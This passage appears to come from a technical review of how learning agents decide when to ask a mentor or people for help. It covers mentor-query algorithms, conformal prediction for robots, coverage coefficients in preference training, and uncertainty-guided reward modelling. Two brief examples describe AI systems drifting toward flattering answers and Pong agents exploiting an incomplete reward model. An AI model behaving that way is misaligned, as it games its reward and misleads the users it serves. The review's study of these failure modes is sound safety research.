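Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, developed a version of this view for settings such as surgery or driving, where a single mistake can be irreparable. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) of an action y is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far.

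The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs over all T steps, which is the probability of getting through the whole run. A good average payoff is not enough, because an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor.

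The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor to go to zero as T grows. The mentor need not be perfect, but low regret only means that the agent is nearly as safe as the mentor, which is not enough if the mentor is reckless.

To act on an input it has never asked about, the agent has to borrow from one it has. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that permits this local generalization. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on x. Then for any inputs x and x′,

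|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in the chance of survival when the agent, facing x, does what the mentor did on x′. The right side is the distance between the two inputs times a constant L. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.002. If they are 5 apart, it could lower that chance by 0.5, so the agent should ask.

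### Why few questions can mean near-certain disaster

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking for help falls toward zero is, on some problems, almost sure to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

In their construction, inputs arrive at random between 0 and 1, a range divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can change from section to section without violating the inequality. A learner that asks about one section therefore learns nothing about the next.

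Suppose L is 1 and there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those, and is wrong about half the time, on roughly 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave a survival chance of about 1 in 80,000. Knowing L and the whole sequence of inputs in advance wouldn't help the agent.

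The construction depends on a mentor whose behavior has no pattern across sections. For the positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of two actions. Rules of the form "brake above some speed" have a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule brakes at 30 but not at 50. If this dimension is finite, the result holds as long as the inputs aren't too concentrated in any small region. If the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, is finite, the result holds even when an adversary chooses the inputs freely.

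The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The agent draws up a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each the same weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability, it asks the mentor whatever the input is, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. It selects a policy, usually at random in proportion to the weights, and notes the action this policy proposes.
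4. It searches its stored cases for those in which the mentor took the proposed action. If the nearest is within a threshold distance, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does and stores the case.

The weighting limits how often the proposed action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the damage from each such mistake. Because the mentor took the proposed action on a nearby input, the damage is at most L times the threshold. Ten mistakes of at most 0.002 each lower the chance of survival by at most 2 percentage points. The agent uses a tighter threshold for longer runs, and the total damage goes to zero even though the number of mistakes may grow.

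The distance check is the only part of the algorithm that doesn't use hypotheses. The rest uses a list of policies, and the theorem still assumes realizability, meaning that the mentor's policy is in the class. If that assumption failed, the agent might make many more mistakes, but the distance check would still keep each one small. The failure would do more harm to a "Knows What It Knows" learner, which can stop asking while it is badly wrong.

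The guarantee is about very long runs. If n numbers describe each input, the bound on regret after T steps shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)). When n is 10, this factor is still about 0.52 after a million steps, and the bound multiplies it by a logarithm and several constants.

### Environments with no way back

This model scores the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so an agent that has driven into a ditch is judged against what the mentor would do in the ditch, which is too lenient. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead starts the agent and the mentor in the same state and lets them act separately. In this setting, some states can't be left and there are no resets.

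Without help, an agent in such a world may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and have no way to tell which is which. Plaut and colleagues prove that with a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average shortfall per step and its rate of asking both go to zero, even with infinitely many states. The algorithm is much the same as before. One wrong action can put the agent on a worse path for all the remaining steps, so they bound the lost reward by T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. Since that regret shrinks as T grows, the product grows more slowly than T.

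The number of questions may grow only slightly more slowly than the number of steps, T. The bound on it grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the dimension. Leaving out constants, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions in one dimension, 530,000 in ten and 930,000 in a hundred. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs so many questions partly because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the entire space by asking. They expect that an initial dataset would help considerably.

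A mentor may also be unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) give an agent a policy that works on familiar inputs and let it follow the policy or abstain for a reward of zero. The reward for following the policy is at most 1 but has no lower limit. They prove that an agent that always acts on its first input, however unfamiliar, can have infinite expected regret. If every input is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret goes to zero, because it cannot experiment safely. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar inputs, and stops acting in parts of that region where the evidence shows harm.

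Uncertainty, as well as distance, can prompt an agent to call a mentor. The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) hands over control when a Bayesian mixture over a universal set of hypotheses is too uncertain. The paper proves that the agent's optimizing policy won't trigger any given event with a short description before a mentor does, but it leaves a version that a computer could run to future work.

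### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction lets the user choose an error rate instead of trying to prevent every serious mistake. It checks how much confidence the model gave the right answer in past cases where that answer is known. It then uses the results to work out how many possible answers the model should keep for the next case.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method, under the name KnowNo, to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. A language model proposes four next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and reads the model's confidence in each option.

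To see how the calibration works, suppose the model gave the right option the following confidence in nine earlier cases:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.20

The user wants the right option to be in the set at least 80 percent of the time. The error score of each case is one minus its confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.80. With N cases and an allowed failure rate ε, the method takes the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-lowest score is 0.55. The set for a new case contains every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

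If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.46, both go into the set and the robot asks which one the user meant. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that bowl goes into the set and the robot proceeds.

The 80 percent comes from a counting argument. If the new case and the nine old ones come from the same source, the new case's unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so the probability that it is among the lowest eight is 8/10. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, although a poor model produces larger sets and more questions.

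When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with the older GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, the system still reached its target success rate of 85 percent, but it asked for help in 86 percent of cases instead of 67. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated tastes, with a target of 75 percent. It completed 74 percent of the tasks over 50 trials, compared with 38 percent when it never asked for help. It asked on 58 percent of steps and at least once in 92 percent of trials. A simpler method that added up the model's raw confidences had about the same success but asked for help on 72 percent of steps.

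That is a lot of questions, and raising the target produces more. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) therefore fine-tune the language model to account for the later calibration. When the set already contains the right action, their training objective penalizes the wrong action with the highest confidence if that confidence also exceeds the threshold. They report smaller sets and fewer requests for help in simulated planning tasks than with ordinary fine-tuning. Calibrating again after training preserves the guarantee.

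### When the system changes what it meets

The counting argument holds only if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The brightness network from the tank example shows what can happen when they are not. Calibrating it on photographs from the original shoot, where it is always right, gives error scores of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.99. When a Soviet tank appears under cloud, the network gives "American" 0.99. That is the only answer in the set, so the system acts without asking.

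A system can also break exchangeability by its own actions. For example, a kitchen robot that starts stacking bowls to save space will soon meet stacked bowls, which were rare in the calibration cases. Ren and colleagues handle part of this problem by treating a whole task as one case and scoring it by the lowest confidence the model gives to any correct step. Steps within a task may then depend on each other, as long as whole tasks keep coming from the same source.

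This no longer works if the system keeps learning from the cases it encounters. As *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes, each new policy depends on past observations and determines which observations come next. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in principle handle any such dependence. The fully general version requires far too much computation to run, but they derive practical algorithms for several distribution shifts that a learning system itself causes.

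Even with exchangeability, 95 percent may not be enough. The figure is an average over cases, so all the failures could fall on one rare kind of case. Failures also accumulate. A robot that carries out 20 independent tasks, each with a 95 percent chance of success, has a 36 percent chance of getting all of them right. The mentor model, by contrast, limits the total risk over the whole run.

Choosing a lower failure rate ε requires more labeled cases. With N cases, the rank (N + 1)(1 − ε) has to be at most N, so ε can't be smaller than 1/(N + 1). Below that limit, the set has to include every option and the robot always asks. The lowest rate that can be chosen is 10 percent with nine cases and about 0.25 percent with the 400 that Ren and colleagues used. Labeling 400 multi-step examples took them about four hours. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would require 9,999 cases, which would take around 100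 hours to label.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to limit how far a system may change its behavior. It starts with an old policy known to be safe and a new one that performs better but may be unsafe. The probability that each policy takes any given action is known. If the new policy takes an action four times as often as the old one, each old observation of that action counts four times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. Calibration on the old data then selects a cap on this ratio, and the system rejects some of the new policy's proposals to stay under it. The expected rate of violations stays within the user's tolerance, provided actions keep having the same effects.

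### How far a policy strays from its data

The same ratio can measure whether preference data cover the behavior that a language model learns from them. In the usual setup, a data policy μ writes the answers that people compare, and training produces a new policy π. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio between their probabilities over all prompts x and answers y:

C = max π(y | x) / μ(y | x)

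Suppose the data policy gives a certain kind of answer, perhaps one that flatters the user, once in every 1,000 answers. A set of 5,000 comparisons contains 10,000 answers, so this kind appears about 10 times. If the new policy gives it half the time, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.5/0.001 = 500.

This coefficient limits how much an error can grow. If a reward model is off by 1 point on the flattering responses and exactly right on everything else, its average error is only 0.001 on the data but 0.5 under the new policy, which is 500 times as large. The coefficient can't be lower when it is calculated for individual answers rather than kinds of answer, and it is often much higher, because any exact long text is rare under any policy.

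How much coverage training needs depends on the method. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two common ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly from the stored comparisons. Online reinforcement learning first trains a reward model, then samples new answers from the language model and penalizes it for drifting from its starting point. They prove that DPO needs data that cover every policy it might reach, while the online method needs coverage only of policies near the start. But the penalty limits only the average drift over answers, and with an average of 5 nats, an answer the trained model gives often can still be tens of thousands of times more likely than it was at the start.

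Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly been about learning with less coverage. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) replaces the maximum ratio with the average ratio under the new policy, which would be about 250 in the example, and shows that a policy trained on a fixed dataset can compete with any policy the data cover well. According to *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a learner that maximizes its estimated reward needs coverage of all the policies it might choose, while one that gives pessimistic scores to poorly covered answers needs coverage of only the best policy. Pessimism is harder to implement, though.

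A developer can also improve the coverage itself. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies training that repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's own answers. It proves that a suitable way of sampling the first answers, which can be computed before training, guarantees nearly optimal coverage in all later rounds. In the example, the developer would gather new comparisons once flattering answers became common and would no longer depend on the original ten.

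The ratio is useful as a warning signal because it leads to a definite action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests a rule of thumb for a fixed dataset. It treats an estimated coefficient below 30 as reasonable and recommends extra validation between 30 and 100. Above 100, it advises against deployment until there are more data or the policy has moved back toward the old one. A ratio of 500 would fall in the last group.

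However, the estimate can be hard to get. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a related measure of how well a pretrained model covers good responses. They point out that nobody can estimate it in general, because the probabilities behind the training text are unknown. A developer whose own model wrote the compared answers can compute each answer's probability from that model, but if people wrote them, the developer has to estimate μ first. Either way, a single answer's ratio is of limited use unless someone chooses kinds of answers and groups the answers accordingly.

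### Features that demonstrations barely constrain

A learner's data can cover one aspect of a task poorly and the others well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of a person who guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or does care but was too busy with the cup.

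Merker and colleagues describe each path by a few features φᵢ, such as the distance to the laptop and the tilt of the cup. The probability of a demonstrated path τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the term disappears and every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

To find neglected features, their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations. If someone controls the tilt carefully, it hardly varies, while a neglected distance varies widely. Since some features naturally vary more than others, the method simulates many demonstrations with and without attention to each feature. It then compares the observed variances with the simulated ones and selects the most probable set of neglected features. A language model removes features that a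 typical person wouldn't consider relevant to the task, such as the distance to a fork.

The robot then tells the person, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns from them, it gives that feature a high β in the new demonstrations and a low β in the original ones.

In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the intended reward faster than requests about randomly chosen features. The size of the advantage depended on which features the demonstrations had neglected. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other features happened to be good on height too.

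The evidence from people is thinner. Twelve participants guided a real robot arm under three conditions: they got no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned so far, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. On a normalized scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when participants heard the uncertain feature, but got worse by 0.018 when they got no guidance and by 0.016 when they watched the robot.

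Those differences partly reflect the weighting. When the robot treated the new demonstrations as targeted in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. When it treated none of them as targeted, the explanation condition also got worse, by 0.017. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the robot treating the new demonstrations as targeted than from the demonstrations being better. The explanations also didn't reduce the participants' reported workload, and only five of the twelve preferred them, while five preferred watching the robot. The study didn't test detection, since the explanation always named the right feature.

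The variance test probably also misses one kind of gap. If the laptop stood in a far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the arm might hardly vary, and the method would treat this as a sign of careful attention. The tank photographs have a similar problem. Weather varies a lot in them, but always together with tank type, and a test that examines one feature at a time can't detect that.

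### Which cases count as similar

All these methods depend on how they describe a case. The main objection to using distance is that it helps only if nearby cases deserve the same treatment, and the description has to ensure this.

Suppose the mentor has labeled the 200 tank photographs, and the agent compares new ones with them pixel by pixel. Most of each picture is sky, so a change of weather moves a photograph by 1 unit and a change of tank by only 0.1. A Soviet tank under cloud then lies 0.1 from the clouded American tanks. If the policy in use proposes "American" and the threshold is 0.3, the agent finds a stored American tank within the threshold and doesn't ask. If weather and tank type instead each count for 1 unit, the same photograph is 1 unit from every stored case, and the agent asks. Whether the distance check works therefore depends on how the photographs are described.

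Plaut and colleagues anticipate the objection with an example from medicine. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate local generalization, but a better description would place the two spots far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need to have this better description or know L. It only needs a way to measure the distance to the nearest stored case, and they argue that recognizing unfamiliar cases is easier than building a full description. They also show that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for simple classes of mentor policies.

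This reduces what the agent must be able to do, but getting the right distances is still hard. A device that reports them has to treat the clouded Soviet tank as far from the clouded American ones, so it must already respond to tank type. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs perfect distances, and that having them is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

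A cautious designer could count every difference between cases, even the number of birds in the frame. The agent would then rarely mistake a new case for a familiar one. But each added difference is another dimension, and with a hundred dimensions the bound already allows questions on about 93 percent of a million steps. To lower that percentage, the designer has to decide which differences don't matter, which raises the same circular problem as deciding which gaps are worth a question.

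## The view that a large model's doubt can be estimated and used to choose questions

Nobody can list the rules a large language model might have learned or reliably measure the distance between two of its answers, so many researchers settle for estimating the model's doubt. They train the model to give several plausible scores for the same answer, treat the spread of those scores as epistemic uncertainty, and ask people about the answers where the spread is widest.

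Most of this work concerns reward models, because the judgments that train them take people a long time to make. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries take more than four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes for each. If a tenth of the comparisons would train the model as well, most of that time could be saved.

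### How comparisons become scores

The usual reward model follows a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y and y′, the model computes the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′) and predicts that

P(people prefer y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

This is the S-shaped function from earlier, which turns scores of 3 and 1 into a preference of 88 percent. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

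Training adjusts the network to make the recorded judgments more probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. If the model gave one answer a probability of 88 percent, the penalty is about 0.13 if the annotator chose that answer and about 2.1 if the annotator chose the other.

A single model of this kind can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a prediction of 50 percent. The formula treats each judgment as a weighted coin flip, which accounts only for aleatoric uncertainty. To express epistemic uncertainty, the learner needs a range of scoring functions that all fit the data.

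### Getting a spread of scores

The most direct way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several complete models, each with different random starting weights or a different sample of the data. The models should give similar scores where the data determine the answer, and their scores may differ elsewhere. But training and running ten large networks takes about ten times as much computation as one, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less.

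One substitute is an ensemble whose members share most of the network. The shared part, called the backbone, is the main body of a language model and turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, the embedding. Each member has its own head, a small network that turns the embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several such methods, uses 20 heads and penalizes each one for moving far from its random starting weights, which keeps the heads different where the data don't make them agree. A second penalty keeps the scores centered near zero, which prevents the meaningless disagreement over constants that Eisenstein and colleagues had to remove.

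Heads can differ only in how they score an embedding. *RewardUQ* also tests an ensemble of eight adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the layers of the backbone. These let the ensemble's members differ in how they process the text as well.

Random prior networks also make the heads differ. Each member of the ensemble is the sum of two small networks, a prior network whose random weights never change and a differential network that learns. Suppose the priors of two members give an answer scores of +2 and −1, and the comparisons imply a score of 1. The differential networks then learn −1 and +2, so that both sums equal 1. On an answer unlike anything in the data, training has not fitted the differential networks to offset the priors, so the two sums can stay far apart. A network with this kind of ensemble is an example of an epistemic neural network, which takes a member's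 index as an extra input and can give a different score for each index.

Dropout can estimate a model's doubt using only one trained network. During training, it switches off a random subset of the network's units at each step. If the developer leaves it on afterwards and scores the same answer 20 times, the scores vary, and their spread is the estimate.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained model, and it measures how quickly the training penalty rises as the weights move away from their best values. A steep rise in some direction means the data determine the weights closely there, but if the penalty hardly rises, many other weights would have fitted about as well. The matrix H that records this curvature is far too large to compute for a whole language model, so *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and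 Formentin, 2025) applies the method only to its reward model's last layer, which has about 512 weights.

*RewardUQ* uses a simplified version in which H is the identity matrix times a constant λ, plus the sum of dᵢdᵢᵀ over all comparisons, where dᵢ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers. The uncertainty about the score difference of a new pair with embedding difference d is √(dᵀH⁻¹d). Suppose the embedding has two entries, accuracy and confident tone, and in all 99 comparisons the preferred answer is one unit ahead on both. With λ = 1, the uncertainty about a new pair that differs in the same way is 0.10. If instead one answer is one unit ahead on accuracy and the other is one unit ahead on confident tone, the uncertainty is 1.41, or 14 times as much.

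Accuracy and tone coincide in these comparisons, as tank type and weather did in the photographs. The method detects this problem, whereas Merker and colleagues' test, which examined one feature at a time, could not. However, the method takes the embedding as given, so detection depends on the embedding recording accuracy and tone separately.

### Early attempts at choosing comparisons

Active preference learning uses estimates of a model's doubt to decide which comparisons to send to people. The most common rule picks the pair of answers whose predicted preference varies most across an ensemble of models. Suppose half the models predict a 0.9 probability that people prefer the first answer and the other half predict 0.1. The average is 0.5 and each prediction is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. If every model predicts 0.5 for another pair, the average is the same but the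 variance is 0. The first pair is worth asking people about because the models disagree, whereas for the second they agree that people are equally likely to prefer either answer.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using human judgments. People watched two clips of one or two seconds each and chose the better one. To choose which pairs to show, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those with the highest variance across its three reward predictors.

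They then replaced this selection with random choice to see what it contributed. They called their uncertainty estimate a crude approximation and reported that selecting by it made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving later reviewed the results and counted an improvement in about three quarters of the tasks.

The timing of the questions also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the tennis-like game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endlessly repeating rallies. Asking questions throughout training prevented this because the questions covered the agent's new behavior.

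Gleave and Irving applied the method to language. They fine-tuned an ensemble of reward models from one pretrained network of 417 million parameters, using human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At each step the system drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one on which the ensemble's predictions had the highest variance, up to a total of 4,096 labels. These reward models were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

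To find out why, they trained another reward model on the full dataset and used its predictions as the true labels for training new ensembles. This let them check each ensemble's uncertainty about a comparison against its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 means that uncertainty and error put the comparisons in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was a weak predictor of its errors.

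Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they had all started from the same pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that reward models disagreed much more when they came from different pretraining runs, which fits this explanation. But staying close to the pretrained network also lets a developer manage with few labels, so moving the members further from it to make them more diverse would require more labels.

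The number of candidate questions also matters. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), six people each labeled 100 comparisons for a simulated maze. An agent trained on 15 of the 600 comparisons scored 122.5 when they were chosen at random and 122.6 when they were chosen by ensemble disagreement. Choosing by disagreement consistently beat random choice when the pool was far larger, presumably because it held more informative comparisons.

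### Google DeepMind's large experiment

The strongest evidence for the approach comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, fine-tuned a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on a varied set of 200,000 prompts, covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks. The reward model used the same backbone, with one main head for its best estimate and 100 further members, each made of a prior network and a differential network. These additions increased the number of parameters by well under 5 percent. Training then repeated the following cycle for each batch of 64 prompts:

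1. The current language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. The 100 members each predict the preference for every pair.
3. The system sends the pair with the highest variance to a rater, who picks the better answer.
4. The choices update the backbone and the main head. They also update the differential networks, though these updates leave the backbone alone.
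5. The updated reward model scores answers, and the language model learns to produce more of the better ones.

One prompt asked whether a remark about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second comparison can help the reward model learn which answer is right.

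Asghari and colleagues generated this example with the initial reward model, before training it on any labels. At that point, the variance can only reflect how differently the random networks respond to the two embeddings. Some of the method's benefit may therefore come from comparing answers that differ in content, and a simpler rule might select such answers without estimating doubt.

The main result is that the new method, with fewer than 20,000 comparisons, matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. Offline training collects all its comparisons on answers from the original model and only then trains the reward model and the language model. Both methods were scored by how often the rater preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 1,000 new prompts.

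The rater was a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Asghari and colleagues argue that its preferences are more complex than anything the Gemma models can represent, which makes the results more likely to carry over to people. The argument is reasonable, but the simulator also makes the task easier in some ways. It draws each choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, so the reward model's assumption about noise is exactly right. It also has one fixed set of preferences, unlike a group of annotators. The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the outcome, so the experiment couldn't detect a preference that the simulator had learned wrongly from people.

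The paper also predicts a thousandfold gain at a million labels, meaning that offline training would need a billion labels to do as well. The prediction comes from fitting a curve to each method's results and extending it. A billion labels is 5,000 times the 200,000 prompts in the experiment, so a small error in the shape of the curve would change the prediction greatly.

### How much the uncertainty contributed

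The tenfold gain combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that updates both models after every batch and, like the full method, samples 16 answers per prompt, but sends a random pair to the rater. Nearly all of the difference between this version and the full method is due to the uncertainty estimate. The difference between this version and offline training comes from asking about the model's current answers and from two changes to how the language model learns. The first adds a small positive constant to every training signal; without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The second trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers as well as on the pair the rater saw.

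They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains. But the tenfold and thousandfold figures both compare the full method with offline training, so neither measures how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. Christiano and colleagues' experiments are a reason to consider the two effects separately, because asking questions throughout training helped even where choosing them by variance didn't.

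Another 2026 experiment found that choosing the most uncertain pair can do harm. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) gathered answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight models and used different rules to pick two of them for a language model to judge. They trained a reward model on each resulting dataset and separately used direct preference optimization (DPO) to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model on it. The table shows the improvement over the untrained starting point under each rule. Melikidze and colleagues consider differences of at least 0.008 in the first results column and 0.02 in the second to be significant.

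| Rule for picking the pair | Gain in fine-tuned model | Gain in reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Sampled best against sampled worst (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always the same large and small model (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Picking the most uncertain pair was about as good as random choice for the reward model and clearly worse for fine-tuning. Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules, DeltaUCB and DRTS, that select pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. Both rules use the uncertainty estimate, but it can't be essential for fine-tuning, because the best rule for fine-tuning uses no estimate and no labels. That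 rule always counts the answer of a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the answer of a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

This can be reconciled with Google DeepMind's result. A reward model can benefit from a comparison between two mediocre answers if it resolves a doubt about their scores. DPO, by contrast, pushes the language model toward the preferred answer in each pair, so it needs pairs in which that answer is good and the other is worse. Asghari and colleagues' system selects uncertain pairs for comparison, but also trains the language model on pairs with a large gap in predicted score.

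*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly disappointing results with DPO on models of up to seven billion parameters. Its active method showed no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. It did prevent some collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. With one judge, that model lost an average of 9.6 points on standard benchmarks under random selection and almost nothing under active selection. However, the method selects prompts on which the language model's own answers vary widely, which can happen because many answers are acceptable. The experiment therefore didn't test disagreement among reward models.

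The gains from choosing questions also vary outside language tasks. An experiment in *LEMUR* (2026), which trains simulated robots on conflicting preferences, found that asking about the most uncertain pairs helped modestly and that random choice achieved most of the possible return. The amount of behavior each question covered mattered more than how the pairs were chosen.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, had more success with small reward networks and only 60 questions per task. Their method, PreferenceEKF, uses a version of the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track a moving object from noisy readings, to track the network's weights. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the weights and the uncertainty of that estimate. To keep the calculation small, it tracks the weights in only 200 directions. On 12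 simulated control tasks with synthetic labels, it predicted new preferences at least as well as ensembles, dropout, the Laplace approximation and a slower sampling method, and it ran about five times as fast as the ensemble.

Zhou and Biyik also tried three rules for choosing questions, and information gain was the only one with which all five methods did at least as well as random choice. Information gain is the epistemic term from the entropy formula in the first section, computed for each possible question. If two members predict 0.6 and 0.4, the variance is 0.01 and the expected gain is 0.03 bits. If they predict 0.99 and 0.79, the variance is the same, but the expected gain is 0.09 bits, because a less random answer is better evidence of which member is right.

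Agents trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well whichever active method chose the questions. When the labels came from a crowd with differing preferences, none of the methods predicted them well. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach would work for reward models the size of large language models.

### Comparing the estimates themselves

These experiments judge an uncertainty estimate by how it affects training results, which also depend on the selection rule, the data and the optimizer. *RewardUQ* tests the estimates directly. Each method gives an answer a score r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a constant chosen by the developer. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. With scores of 3 and 1, u = 0.4 for both and β = 2, the intervals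 run from 2.2 to 3.8 and from 0.2 to 1.8, so the prediction is confident.

This sorts all predictions into four groups, confident or unconfident and right or wrong. A good method makes many predictions that are confident and right and few that are confident and wrong. *RewardUQ* combines the two rates into one score:

score = CT / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2A)

A is overall accuracy, CT is the share of all predictions that are confident and true, and CF is the share that are confident and false. If A is 80 percent, CT is 50 percent and CF is 5 percent, the score is 0.60 − 0.14 = 0.46.

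Expected calibration error groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and how often people made the predicted choice. A second measure of calibration is how far the actual frequencies fall outside the stated bounds.

The study trained ensembles of heads, ensembles of adapters, dropout models and last-layer Laplace models on three preference datasets, each with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons. It started from Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or from versions with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. It tested all the resulting models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench. Calibration error was mostly below 0.10 and the error of the bounds mostly below 0.04, with little difference between methods.

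The Laplace approximation had the best combined score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher on one of the datasets. Model size and the choice of starting model affected results the most. Methods that keep the backbone fixed, such as these two, did much better when the backbone had already learned to judge answers. This makes sense because their uncertainty estimates can only reflect distinctions that the embedding captures.

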